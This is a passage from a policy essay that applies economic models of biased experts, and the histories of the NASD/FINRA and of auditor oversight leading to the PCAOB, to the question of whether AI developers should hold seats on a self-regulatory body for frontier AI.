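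The overseer can also delegate within limits. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, looked for the best binding arrangement when the two sides cannot pay each other. In this example, the best arrangement lets the developer choose any rule at least as strict as a fixed floor. The floor should equal the bias if the bias is 0.5 or less. If the bias is larger, the overseer should set the rule itself. The table gives the overseer's average loss under each arrangement.

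| Developer's bias | Ignore the developer | Take advice | Let the developer decide | Let the developer decide above a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

A statute that set minimum requirements and left the rest to an industry body would be roughly this kind of floor. More discussion is a poor substitute for one. Goltsman and colleagues show that further rounds of discussion, or a neutral mediator who deliberately blurs the developer's messages, can improve on a single round of advice. But at a bias of 0.1, the decision-maker's expected loss falls only from 0.031 to 0.030.

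### Votes, vetoes and go-betweens

A developer with one vote in fifteen falls between an adviser and the decision-maker. It decides the outcome if the other fourteen members split evenly, but if they all agree, it can influence them only by what it says. So the model's case for delegation is a case for industry control, and it supports a minority seat only to the extent that the developer's vote decides the outcome.

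Dessein also finds cases in which the decision-maker should hand control to an intermediary. Suppose the developer's bias is 0.3, and the overseer appoints an independent chair who wants rules 0.15 laxer than the overseer does. The developer tells the chair more than it would tell the overseer, because it disagrees with the chair less. The overseer's loss falls to about 0.066, which is lower than if the overseer ignored the developer or let it decide. This gives some support to Thomas's plan to give industry members a say in choosing the independents, but only if the independents lean just part of the way toward industry. A floor would do better still.

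A supervising agency that can only approve or reject rules has a veto. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who fears rejection proposes whatever will pass, so the proposal reflects less of what the expert knows. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* reaches the opposite result in a model where the expert may make low-quality proposals. In that model, the veto is worth having if it deters such proposals and they would otherwise be common enough. This model seems closer to an AI standards body, whose members could save themselves trouble by writing standards they already meet.

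Whether to release a model is often a yes-or-no decision, and for such decisions an adviser may have as much influence as someone with the authority to decide. *Accept or reject* analyses an expert who recommends that a decision-maker accept or reject a project. If the decision-maker has no information of its own, informative advice leads to the same outcome as letting the expert decide. The expert recommends accepting some bad projects along with enough good ones that the decision-maker still does best to follow the recommendation. A more biased expert gets more bad projects through. Taking away a developer's vote on releases would therefore achieve little if the remaining members had no information beyond the developer's recommendation.

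### Adding a second expert

Adding a second developer may not improve the advice an oversight body gets if both developers are biased in the same direction. Krishna and Morgan modelled two experts who both know the right answer, speak in turn, and have biases that everyone knows. If both lean the same way, the decision-maker can do no better than to consult the less biased one alone. In their example, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9. Consulting only the less biased expert leaves the decision-maker with a loss of 0.0083. Relying on both raises the loss to at least 0.0247, because the less biased expert has to allow for how the other will respond and reveals less.

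Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't know all the same things, so an overseer would probably learn more from all three than from one. But where they know the same things and all want a laxer rule, giving seats to a second and third developer adds little.

Adding a second expert with the opposite bias helps a great deal. In the earlier example, the developer wants rules that are 0.1 too lax. Now a public interest group also knows the right answer but wants rules that are too strict. The group proposes a rule first. The developer can accept it or make a counterproposal, which the overseer adopts only if it is at least 0.2 laxer than the group's.

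Suppose the right strictness is 0.6 and the developer wants 0.5. If the group proposes 0.6, the developer would have to counter with 0.4 or less, which is no closer to what it wants, so it accepts 0.6. If the group exaggerates and proposes 0.7, the developer counters with 0.5, and the group ends up with a laxer rule than if it had been honest.

This works whenever the right strictness is above 0.2. Below 0.2, a counterproposal would have to be less than 0, which the overseer would never believe. The average loss is about 0.0007, far lower than with any arrangement in the table. Even with a developer bias of 0.4, the loss is 0.043, about half of what it is when the overseer ignores everyone.

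The order of speaking can matter. If the group is so extreme that it would always prefer the strictest possible rule, it has to speak first and the more moderate developer second. If both are extremists, the overseer learns nothing. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), finds that an extended debate that allows rebuttal may bring out the whole truth.

The opponent can be another developer instead of a public interest group. A company that sells closed models might argue for strict limits on releasing weights, and an open-weight developer might argue against them. A board with both would learn more about that question than a board with three closed-model companies. The two would probably lean the same way on a rule that burdens every developer, such as a mandatory delay before release, and the board would then need an opponent from outside the industry.

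### A third party who can act

Krishna and Morgan's opposing expert already knows the answer and only has to speak. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* concerns a public interest group that also has to find out what is happening and be able to act on it. It would give the group all the information that the regulator has, a seat when the regulator negotiates with a company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

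A company gains from capturing its regulator because the regulator then overlooks violations. If an outside group can see the regulator's files and bring its own case, the company may face a penalty anyway, so it has less reason to capture the regulator. The group may rarely need to sue, since the company knows the group could.

The company could capture the group instead. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for the group's position, and its members to be able to replace leaders who grow too close to the company. They also worry that an overzealous group could punish companies for minor lapses and destroy the trust that lets a regulator solve problems informally. They do not treat all capture as harmful, since a company's influence can make a regulator consider costs that it had overlooked.

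Full access is the difficult part for frontier AI. A group would need to see unreleased models and the results of tests for biological and cyber weapons, which companies and governments have good reason to restrict. Only a few organisations have staff who could use that access, so it would be hard to replace a group that had grown too close to the companies. A seat without the access would be much less useful. Real three-sided boards in Britain and Sweden can help to assess this problem.

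### The threat that government will step in

The government can affect how a self-regulatory organization (SRO) behaves without taking a seat on it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an SRO that investigates its members for fraud and wants them to prosper. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) sets out the steps by which the government affects such an organization.

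An agent who invests a client's money can report a lower return than the investment earned and keep the difference. The client can't see the true return, but the self-regulatory organization (SRO) can discover it at some cost. Frequent investigations and heavy fines would keep agents honest at little cost to clients. If the SRO rarely investigates, clients have to keep agents honest by paying them a large bonus for reporting a good return. The SRO's members are agents who gain from these bonuses, so it investigates less than clients would like. The agents compete for clients, but their joint control of enforcement gives them some monopoly power.

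If the government can see what the self-regulatory organization (SRO) does, it can add investigations of its own. These cost more because the government has less access to information, and clients bear the expense. Some clients leave, which also hurts the agents. The SRO therefore does better to investigate exactly as often as the government would have alone, so that the government has no reason to add more.

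Van Koten and Ortmann tested the prediction in a laboratory, with participants playing the SRO and the government. In the main version, the SRO could investigate 0%, 32% or 67% of the time. Without a government, it would earn most at 32%. With a government, 32% would provoke further investigations, so 67% became more profitable. Participants largely behaved as predicted. However, they could see both sides' payoffs, whereas an AI company has to guess what a government would do and when.

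In this theory, the SRO does just enough to keep the government out. If the government would enforce little, so will the SRO, however capable its staff are. SAFA's founders face a real but unpredictable threat of government intervention, since the government has dropped a planned regulator but has also forced Anthropic to disable a model. The theory also has the government acting for clients, who can take their money elsewhere, unlike people harmed by someone else's misuse of an AI model.

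An SRO can also weaken other checks. Customers penalize firms with bad reputations by avoiding them, and *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that an SRO's investigations can displace these penalties and leave customers worse off. A SAFA certificate might have this effect if businesses stopped asking their own questions about a model once it had passed.

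### How frontier AI differs from the models

The biased-expert model assumes that the developer knows the right answer, but it may be that nobody knows how strict a rule on deceptive models should be. If the developer's knowledge removes only half of the overseer's uncertainty (measured as average squared error), the break-even bias falls from 0.29 to about 0.20. Developers also choose what to find out. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, an expert with authority learns what serves the expert's own interests, while one who has to persuade somebody else may have reason to learn what is useful to both. Advice beats delegation in the cases they identify. A developer without a vote might therefore do more of the safety research that an overseer needs, but only if the overseer ignores evidence that serves only the developer.

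The overseer also doesn't know the size of the bias, which makes delegation riskier. A known bias of 0.25 causes a loss of 0.0625. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, its average is still 0.25, but the expected loss doubles to 0.125, which is more than the loss from ignoring the developer. A company's bias could also grow quickly if a competitor were about to release a better model. Past votes can help the overseer estimate the bias, as they have for members of American drug advisory committees with industry ties.

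Squared error may be the most misleading assumption, because it treats a rule that is 0.1 too strict as just as bad as one that is 0.1 too lax. If a disaster instead became possible whenever a rule was more than 0.05 too lax, a developer with a bias of 0.1 would create that risk every time. A fixed rule of 0.5 would create it only 45% of the time, so ignoring the developer would be safer, even though delegation looked eight times better in the original example. A floor of 0.1 wouldn't help much, because it affects the developer's choice only when the right strictness is below 0.2, and the worst dangers presumably require much stricter rules.

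The last difference favours the overseer. In the model nobody can check what the developer says, but an outside tester can often repeat a safety test. A developer who can prove that a lax rule is enough will do so. The overseer can then assume that a developer who stays silent has worse results, which gives the next-safest developer a reason to publish as well. In theory this continues until only the developer with the worst results has nothing to gain by publishing, and the overseer has learned every developer's results without giving any of them a vote. The argument fails if a silent developer might not have run the test. An overseer could fix this by requiring particular tests and having its own staff repeat some of them.

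## Stockbrokers: how FINRA's board lost its industry majority

American firms that trade shares outside the stock exchanges have regulated themselves under government supervision since 1939. For 57 years they did so through the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), and its member firms held most of the votes on its board. Public members now outnumber industry members on the board of its successor, FINRA, which is the model for several of the AI proposals. The industry lost its majority after the SEC investigated how dealers had used their power at the NASD. The SEC's findings are unusually detailed evidence of what industry members do when they are in control.

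### A regulator that brokers helped to design

Stock exchanges had long disciplined their own members, but no one did the same for firms that traded "over the counter", directly with customers and one another. In 1933 a trade group for investment banks wrote a code of fair competition under a New Deal law that gave such codes legal force. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1935. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, administration officials asked the SEC to enforce the industry's code, but the SEC preferred an independent self-regulator and began drafting a bill with the industry. The bill became the Maloney Act in June 1938. The NASD registered under it in August 1939, and 2,616 firms had joined by the end of the year.

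Firms did not have to join, but members could trade with one another at wholesale prices, while non-members had to pay what the public paid. Most firms therefore had to join to make a profit, though some large sellers of mutual funds dealt only with the public and stayed out (Jennings, *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*, 1964). By 1962 about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered firms were members (Hed-Hofmann, *The Maloney Act Experiment*, 1965). The SEC Historical Society calls the result "government-sanctioned cartelization". Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulator until 1983 (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). So a voluntary body can recruit most of an industry if it controls something that firms need.

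William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the government to hold its powers in reserve, like a loaded shotgun behind the door, and hoped it would never have to use them. The SEC could cancel an NASD rule if fair dealing required it, and could rewrite rules on certain subjects, but it was slow to use such powers. Jennings called the SEC "a rather tame watchdog" that had altered a stock exchange's rules only once in thirty years.

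Before 1975, the SEC also had few ways to punish a self-regulator that failed to enforce its own rules. It could generally only write new rules or end the organization's registration, and ending the NASD's registration would have left the over-the-counter market without a self-regulator. In 1975, Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change rules, review disciplinary decisions and enforce the law directly. The SEC brought cases against four exchanges and clearing organizations, or groups of them, between 1980 and 1992.

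The SEC could reject a rule the NASD proposed or overturn a penalty it imposed, but if the NASD never opened a case, the SEC had no decision to review. It could still bring its own case against the firm, or against the NASD for neglect, but only after finding out what had happened.

### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, American share prices usually moved in eighths of a dollar. Nasdaq was the over-the-counter market that the NASD both owned and regulated. Its competing dealers, called market makers, each posted a bid, at which they would buy a share, and a higher ask, at which they would sell one. The difference between the best bid and the best ask is the inside spread, a cost that small investors could rarely avoid. If the best bid was $20.50 and the best ask was $20.75, someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250. If one dealer raised its bid by an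 eighth, to $20.625, the loss would fall to $125.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks, starting with data from 1991, with 100 stocks of similar price and market value on the New York and American stock exchanges (Eisenbeiss 2002). In 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. This left only quarters, so the inside spread was almost never less than 25 cents.

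High dealing costs would not explain the missing prices, though they could explain a wide spread. A dealer who needed 75 cents between its bid and its ask could quote $20⅛ and $20⅞ as easily as $20 and $20¾. Christie and Schultz considered trading activity, other known influences on spreads, and the theory that traders use coarser prices to simplify negotiation, but none of these explained the pattern.

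That left tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an explicit agreement because each expects the others to do the same. When a dealer posted an odd eighth in one of these stocks, it typically disappeared within two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994). Christie and Schultz said they had no conclusive proof of collusion but could offer no other plausible explanation. Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer, called the study irresponsible and slanderous, and argued that many Nasdaq stocks were riskier and more thinly traded than those on the exchanges.

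Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. A later paper, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994), found that on the 27th dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use many more odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Publicity may not have been the only cause, since an NASD executive had urged dealers at a meeting on 24 May to narrow their spreads. But the cost of dealing in Microsoft shares had presumably not halved overnight, so if dealers could narrow their spreads that quickly, the old spreads had been at least partly a choice.

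The SEC later found that the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally when they traded the same stocks on Instinet, a private system whose quotes the general public could not see. About 85% of their quotes there were better than the best price on Nasdaq. A better quote on Instinet did not change the price at which dealers had to trade with the public, so it did not threaten their profits on ordinary customers.

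Some economists still doubted that the dealers had colluded. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer who matches the best price without having quoted it. A dealer who quotes a better price then attracts few new orders. Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation* describes work for the dealers' lawyers that found collusion "extraordinarily unlikely". Preference trading helps explain why few dealers wanted to quote better prices. But it cannot explain the SEC's finding that dealers telephoned those who did to complain, or refused to trade with them. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had made an explicit agreement, and the SEC's findings did not depend on one.

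### What dealers did with their votes

The SEC opened a formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, reviewed thousands of hours of traders' taped phone calls, and reported in August 1996. The NASD settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The NASD's by-laws always gave member firms a majority on the board. Investors and other groups had some seats, but committees made up mostly of members did much of the daily work. The elected district committees were especially powerful. They admitted new firms, decided whether NASD staff could bring a disciplinary case, and then judged it themselves. Market makers, which numbered 512 by the end of 1995, dominated the committees that oversaw trading. Investors and other brokers had no comparable representation.

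Insiders knew about the pricing convention long before the professors wrote about it. At a meeting of the NASD's Trading Committee in June 1990, one member described it as an "ethic" of the market. Two others said anyone who narrowed a spread would get phone calls asking why. NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff attended the meeting. The committee decided this was an "internal" matter for a dealers' trade association, and the NASD did not investigate.

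In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers in a memo to top management, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD still did not investigate. When Forbes reported the telephone complaints in 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true."

These events weaken the argument that industry members should have votes because of what they know. The dealers did share their inside knowledge with the committee, but it consisted largely of firms that profited from the practice. Two academics exposed the practice using price data. They knew far less about the market than the committee did, but had no reason to keep quiet about what they found.

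Dealers' influence also affected enforcement. Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System automatically filled small orders at the posted price, and market makers disliked the brokers who traded heavily through it. The NASD set up a telephone line for reporting violations of the system's rules and specially inspected some of the firms that used it. Complaints that market makers had refused to honour their quoted prices received much less attention. Complainants had to file in writing, might wait months, and could not get the trade even if they won. When the small-order firms filed several thousand such complaints in 1994, an NASD committee excluded most of them from possible disciplinary action, using criteria that conflicted with the rule.

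The NASD was also lax about late trade reports, which can hide a large trade from other investors while a dealer profits from it. At least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades between February and December 1994 were reported late, forty times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange. The table shows how many formal cases the NASD brought against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York exchange, a group that included the larger firms.

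| Violation | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to honour a quote | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Quoting too wide a spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Breaking trade-reporting rules | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The rule behind the middle row was badly designed, so the row isn't good evidence of a tough regulator. The rule limited each dealer's spread to 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads in the same stock. If a few dealers narrowed their spreads, the others might have to follow or break the rule, so dealers had a reason to discourage each other from narrowing. The SEC required the NASD to repeal the rule or remove the disincentive to narrow spreads.

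The NASD's New York district committee, made up largely of people from market-making firms, also delayed applications from firms that seemed likely to use the small-order system. It encouraged restricting their use of the system in ways the NASD's rules did not allow. People who object to industry seats predict leniency toward insiders and harshness toward their rivals, and the NASD showed both. The SEC said that the NASD had pursued the small-order firms much more energetically than it pursued market makers, though it did not say that the small-order firms were innocent.

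The SEC acknowledged that it shared some of the blame. A 1963 study by its staff had already described dealers who did not honor their quotes, blackballed competitors and shared information about customers' trades. The SEC supervised the NASD throughout the three decades that followed.

### What the NASD had to change

A committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended in 1995 that the NASD separate regulation from running the market and give the public at least half the seats on its boards. The NASD largely accepted this advice, and the SEC's settlement went further. From 1996, non-industry members held a majority on the main board. They did not all have to be public members, because the board was also meant to represent other groups with an interest in the market. The NASD moved its regulatory work into a new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, and the Nasdaq market into another.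 Each subsidiary's board had equal numbers of industry and non-industry members.

District committees lost their power to stop staff from bringing cases. Professional hearing officers with legal training began to preside over disciplinary hearings, though industry members kept a majority on each panel. The NASD also promised to protect its staff from commercial pressure and create an internal audit team that reported directly to the board. It authorised $25 million for enforcement and market surveillance, and committed another $75 million over five years, on top of its 1995 budget.

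Industry members kept their majority on hearing panels. The SEC had just documented how dealers abused their influence, but it still thought their expertise would help in judging individual cases. It took away the dealers' power to decide which cases a panel would hear. An AI standards body could divide the work in the same way, with engineers from the developers helping to interpret a disputed test result and independent staff deciding which models to investigate.

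The changes came too close together to separate out the new board's effect. The SEC was also working on rules that would make dealers display the better prices they offered on private systems, and a regulator with $100 million more to spend should catch more violations under almost any board. The enforcement figures suggest that SEC supervision mattered a good deal. Cases for refusing to honour quotes rose from two in 1994 to thirteen in 1995, and trade-reporting cases rose from three to sixteen, while industry still had its majority. By then the NASD knew that the SEC was concerned about both problems. The increase is roughly what DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts when a self-regulator expects the government to step in.

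The New York Stock Exchange kept industry members on its main board for longer. In 2003 its chairman, Richard Grasso, resigned after an outcry over his pay. The board that had approved the pay included the heads of securities firms that the exchange regulated. The exchange replaced it with a smaller board independent of its member firms, and gave the industry a separate advisory board. The scandal was about pay, not lax enforcement, but it showed that even a simple decision looked suspect when a regulator's chairman had power over the people who set his salary.

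In 2004 the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* asked for comment on changes to the whole self-regulatory system. The law firm WilmerHale's *Self-Regulation Revisited* attributes the review to worries about conflicts of interest, inefficiency and funding.

### FINRA's board today

FINRA began in 2007, when the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. The NASD had by then sold Nasdaq, so the new body did not have to police a market whose profits it also wanted to protect. FINRA now oversees 630,000 people and more than 3,200 firms, which fund it.

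In July 2026 Thomas counted twelve public members and ten industry members on FINRA's board. Firms elect some of the industry members by firm size, and FINRA scheduled an election for that month to fill one small-firm seat and one large-firm seat. The board appoints the public members from candidates recommended by its nominating committee, so the existing board has more influence than any outside group over who represents the public. Someone from the industry can still lead the board. Scott Curtis, its chairman in May 2026, was chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial.

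The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, but it cannot reject one merely because it would have written it differently. Under 15 USC 78s, it must approve a proposed rule that is consistent with the securities laws and the SEC's own regulations. If it considers disapproving a rule, it must explain the grounds and offer a hearing, normally within 180 days of publishing the proposal. In May 2026, for example, the SEC opened proceedings on a FINRA proposal about brokers' outside work on the same day that FINRA amended part of it in response to comments. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, so FINRA cannot avoid a reform simply by not proposing it.

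### Whether a public majority was enough

The frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, which collapsed within a few months of each other in 2008 and 2009, were FINRA's first major test. Both men owned brokerages that FINRA regulated. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that staff had received warnings about Stanford's certificates of deposit years earlier but had not pursued them properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore under FINRA's authority. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which was outside that authority, but the committee thought examiners had missed opportunities to ask about it.

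Both failures came from limited jurisdiction and from staff who did not follow up on what they saw or heard, and neither seems to have depended on how the board voted. The SEC, which has no industry seats and had authority over investment advisers, also repeatedly failed to catch Madoff, so the frauds do not show that industry members corrupted FINRA. They do show that a public majority can do little about a problem that staff never bring to the board.

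Later evidence bears more directly on leniency. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but labeled none in the first year, according to Fortune (2026). SLCG Economic Consulting found at least thirteen firms that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of complaints, regulatory problems and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, and some of those firms' clients may want a tougher FINRA. But even if SLCG was wrong about half of the thirteen, FINRA would still have missed six or seven.

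FINRA has also been easing its oversight. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA now examines certain firms every six years instead of every four and resolves more problems informally. FINRA (2026) says the longer gaps apply where warranted, and that in 2025 firms fixed the problems behind 602 alerts under three new surveillance patterns in its informal programme. This may well be quicker than prosecuting the firms, but the figure doesn't show whether they broke the rules again, which would be a better test of the programme.

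This easing has happened despite a public majority, but industry members may not have caused it. The government has also been pushing for deregulation, and public members may agree with that policy. Publishing each board member's votes would help show whether the public and industry members disagreed.

The public members' independence is also hard to judge from their title alone. As Thomas describes FINRA's definitions, an industry member must have a current or recent association with a member firm, while an independent member must have no material business relationship with one. Someone who spent a career at a brokerage but left long enough ago could apparently qualify as public. That person may be very useful on the board, because they understand the business and no longer depend on it. But they may also share the industry's outlook, which a rule about current business relationships would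 not screen out.

Public members' interests can also change after they join, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". A public member might join a company's board or invest in a firm that does business with brokers. On a board split twelve to ten, one public member who sided with a united industry group would produce a tie, and two would give the industry side a majority. A yearly check of every public member's income and investments would catch some of this drift, and a larger public majority would make any remaining drift less important. Similar problems can affect FINRA's outside reviewers. FINRA chose a law professor and a former SEC commissioner to study its enforcement work, and according to FinTech Global, both had ties to the industry.

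Defenders of self-regulation argue that a government agency could not do the job as well. At FINRA's annual conference in May 2026, Michael Selig, who chairs the federal agency that regulates futures trading, said financial markets were too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called self-regulators a very important part of the system. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, said the model depended on member firms' engagement.

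These are interested parties, but the SEC made a similar case in 1996 while criticising the NASD. It said that self-regulators can add to the government's resources, enforce ethical standards stricter than the law, and respond quickly because their members understand the industry. These are good reasons to involve industry, but none requires giving it most of the votes, and FINRA has operated without an industry majority since 2007.

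Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, is more critical of the financial record. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele accepts a narrow role for self-regulators in AI but opposes letting them replace public oversight. Steele also warns against a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Nasdaq case supports this position fairly well. Academics, journalists, private lawsuits and two government agencies pressured the dealers while their own regulator was defending them. If the country had relied entirely on the NASD, the wide spreads might have lasted much longer.

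The difference in size is another reason for caution in applying FINRA's record to AI. The Washington Examiner article, which supports a FINRA for AI, concedes that FINRA's 3,200 firms make it quite different from a body with a handful of members. It therefore proposes that AI companies should not decide who has to join, and that Congress should have to renew any compulsory scheme after five years. But a large membership did not stop market makers, who were only a fraction of the NASD's members, from controlling the committees that regulated them.

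### What a private regulator cannot decide alone

The Constitution also limits what a private regulator can do, whoever sits on its board. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give a private body coercive power over people unless public officials keep final authority. FINRA can investigate, fine and expel a firm. Almost every broker needs to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

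Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, challenged this power in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the merits. A later review might do little to help a firm that had already closed. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

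The doctrine applies regardless of how many industry members a board has. Even a private board made up entirely of professors would need government review before it could expel a firm in this way. The antitrust rule in the dental examiners case, by contrast, applies when people active in the market control the board. An AI regulator with a large independent majority might therefore meet the antitrust test and still fail the constitutional one.

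An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute argues that the constitutional remedy, close government review, undermines the reason for having a private regulator. A private body may have too much unaccountable power without that review, but the review brings the procedures and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The essay says this has happened in American finance, where the SEC has gradually taken more control since 1975. For AI, it proposes letting several specialised private bodies develop tests and carry out audits under different federal agencies. If a decision would punish a company or block a model, an agency would either make it or promptly review it before it took effect.

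That division would preserve much of the speed. A private body could update a test for biological risks within days, since writing a test does not by itself stop anyone from releasing a model. Blocking a release would take longer, and the delay could be dangerous if the model was already in use. Congress could let the agency order a short emergency suspension while it reviewed the case.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, takes up the same problem in *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026). The abstract, which Legal Theory Blog reproduced in August, calls the case for giving private experts substantial authority over AI serious but incomplete. Besides the usual arguments about expertise and speed, Frazier suggests that other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than an American agency. But self-regulation under government audit has a history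 of recurring failures and constitutional barriers, which Frazier thinks its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, makes a more sweeping objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. Morgan argues that FINRA's leaders exercise executive power and so must be appointed as the Constitution requires for government officers, often with Senate confirmation. The foundation has made this argument in a brief in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. More SEC review would satisfy the appeals court's concern in *Alpine*, but not Morgan's objection to how FINRA's leaders are appointed. If the courts agreed with Morgan, the leaders of an AI regulator with similar powers would have to be government officers too. On Morgan's reading, the president could then dismiss them at will, and the private board would lose the protection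 from political control that Thomas considers one of its main advantages.

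## Auditors: the PCAOB and its limit of two accountants

Stockbrokers lost their majority on their regulator's board in 1996 but kept many of the seats. In 2002, Congress was stricter with auditors, the outside accounting firms that check companies' financial statements. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies, required exactly two of its five members to be accountants, and barred all five from working for an audit firm. AI developers are beginning to face audits too, so somebody will have to decide who oversees, chooses and pays their auditors.

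### Firms that reviewed one another

For about 25 years, auditors regulated themselves under a system they had set up to avoid legislation. In 1977, after bribery scandals and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad, a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether the government should regulate the profession. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association, responded with a programme of peer review. Every three years, each member firm that audited listed companies had its work checked by another firm, which it had usually chosen itself. A Public Oversight Board (POB) oversaw the programme on the public's behalf. By 2001 the programme had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies, according to the POB's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

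*Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) covers 1,982 peer review reports from 1997 to 2007, of which 96.8% gave the audit firm a clean opinion. Firms that got a bad opinion were more likely to change reviewers. Of 26 such firms, 18 (69%) had a different reviewer the next time, compared with 283 of the other 881 (32%). Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review in December 2001, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts it had approved.

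Peer review still did some good. Charles Bowsher, the POB's last chairman, told the Senate in March 2002 that the early reviews had led to real improvements in firms' quality controls. Reviewers were also more likely to give an unfavourable opinion to a direct competitor, according to a summary of the research on an LSE blog. AI developers who reviewed one another might be stricter with rivals too, though their reviews wouldn't necessarily be accurate.

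The POB's membership does not easily explain its weakness. None of its five members in 2001 was working for an audit firm. Two were former partners of large ones, and the others were a former SEC commissioner and two business executives. The board appointed its own members and nominally set its own budget.

But the audit firms' dues funded the POB. The SEC wanted the POB to examine whether the firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. In May 2000 the AICPA section to which the firms belonged refused to pay for these examinations. The five largest firms then agreed to a more limited version, which the POB had still not managed to carry out 21 months later. The POB's formal charter took more than a year to negotiate and initially capped the board's funding at $5.2 million.

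According to Bowsher, the profession's investigators also had no power to compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, and the profession delayed disciplinary cases until any lawsuit was over. Peer reviewers skipped audits that were under investigation or in litigation, which were presumably the ones most worth checking.

In January 2002, weeks after Enron went bankrupt, the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new regulator, which he had worked out privately with the AICPA and the largest firms, without the POB. The POB's members voted unanimously to disband because they thought staying on would mislead the public into believing somebody was overseeing the auditors. The board closed on 1 May. That month *Accounting Profession* (2002), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, called the self-regulatory system "broken" and noted that it largely depended on voluntary contributions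 from the industry.

SAFA could have this problem even with a board made up entirely of outsiders, if its founders could refuse to pay for an investigation they disliked.

### Five members, two accountants

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the PCAOB as a private nonprofit corporation that only Congress can dissolve. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified public accountants. If one of them is the chair, that person must not have practised as an accountant in the five years before the appointment. All members work full time, and none may receive money from an audit firm except fixed payments such as a pension.

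The rule counts people who "have been" accountants, so a retired audit partner takes up one of the two places however long ago they left the profession, whereas a former stockbroker can eventually count as a public member at FINRA. The rule also guarantees the board two people who know the profession from the inside.

The PCAOB's staff also know accounting. The PCAOB hires its own inspectors, who in 2004 had an average of 12 years' experience in public accounting. The accounting scholar Zoe-Vonna Palmrose objected that the old peer reviewers were practising partners and managers with up-to-date knowledge, and that the PCAOB had given up some expertise to look independent. That may be a real loss, but it concerns who does the inspections and has little to do with who votes on the board.

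Most of the PCAOB's money comes from compulsory fees on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. A 2010 law extended the fees to brokers. Google lists the PCAOB among the "industry-funded" regulators that an AI body could be modelled on. This is misleading, because audit firms pay only a small part of the cost. The closest equivalent for AI would be a fee on businesses that rely on AI models, with developers paying very little.

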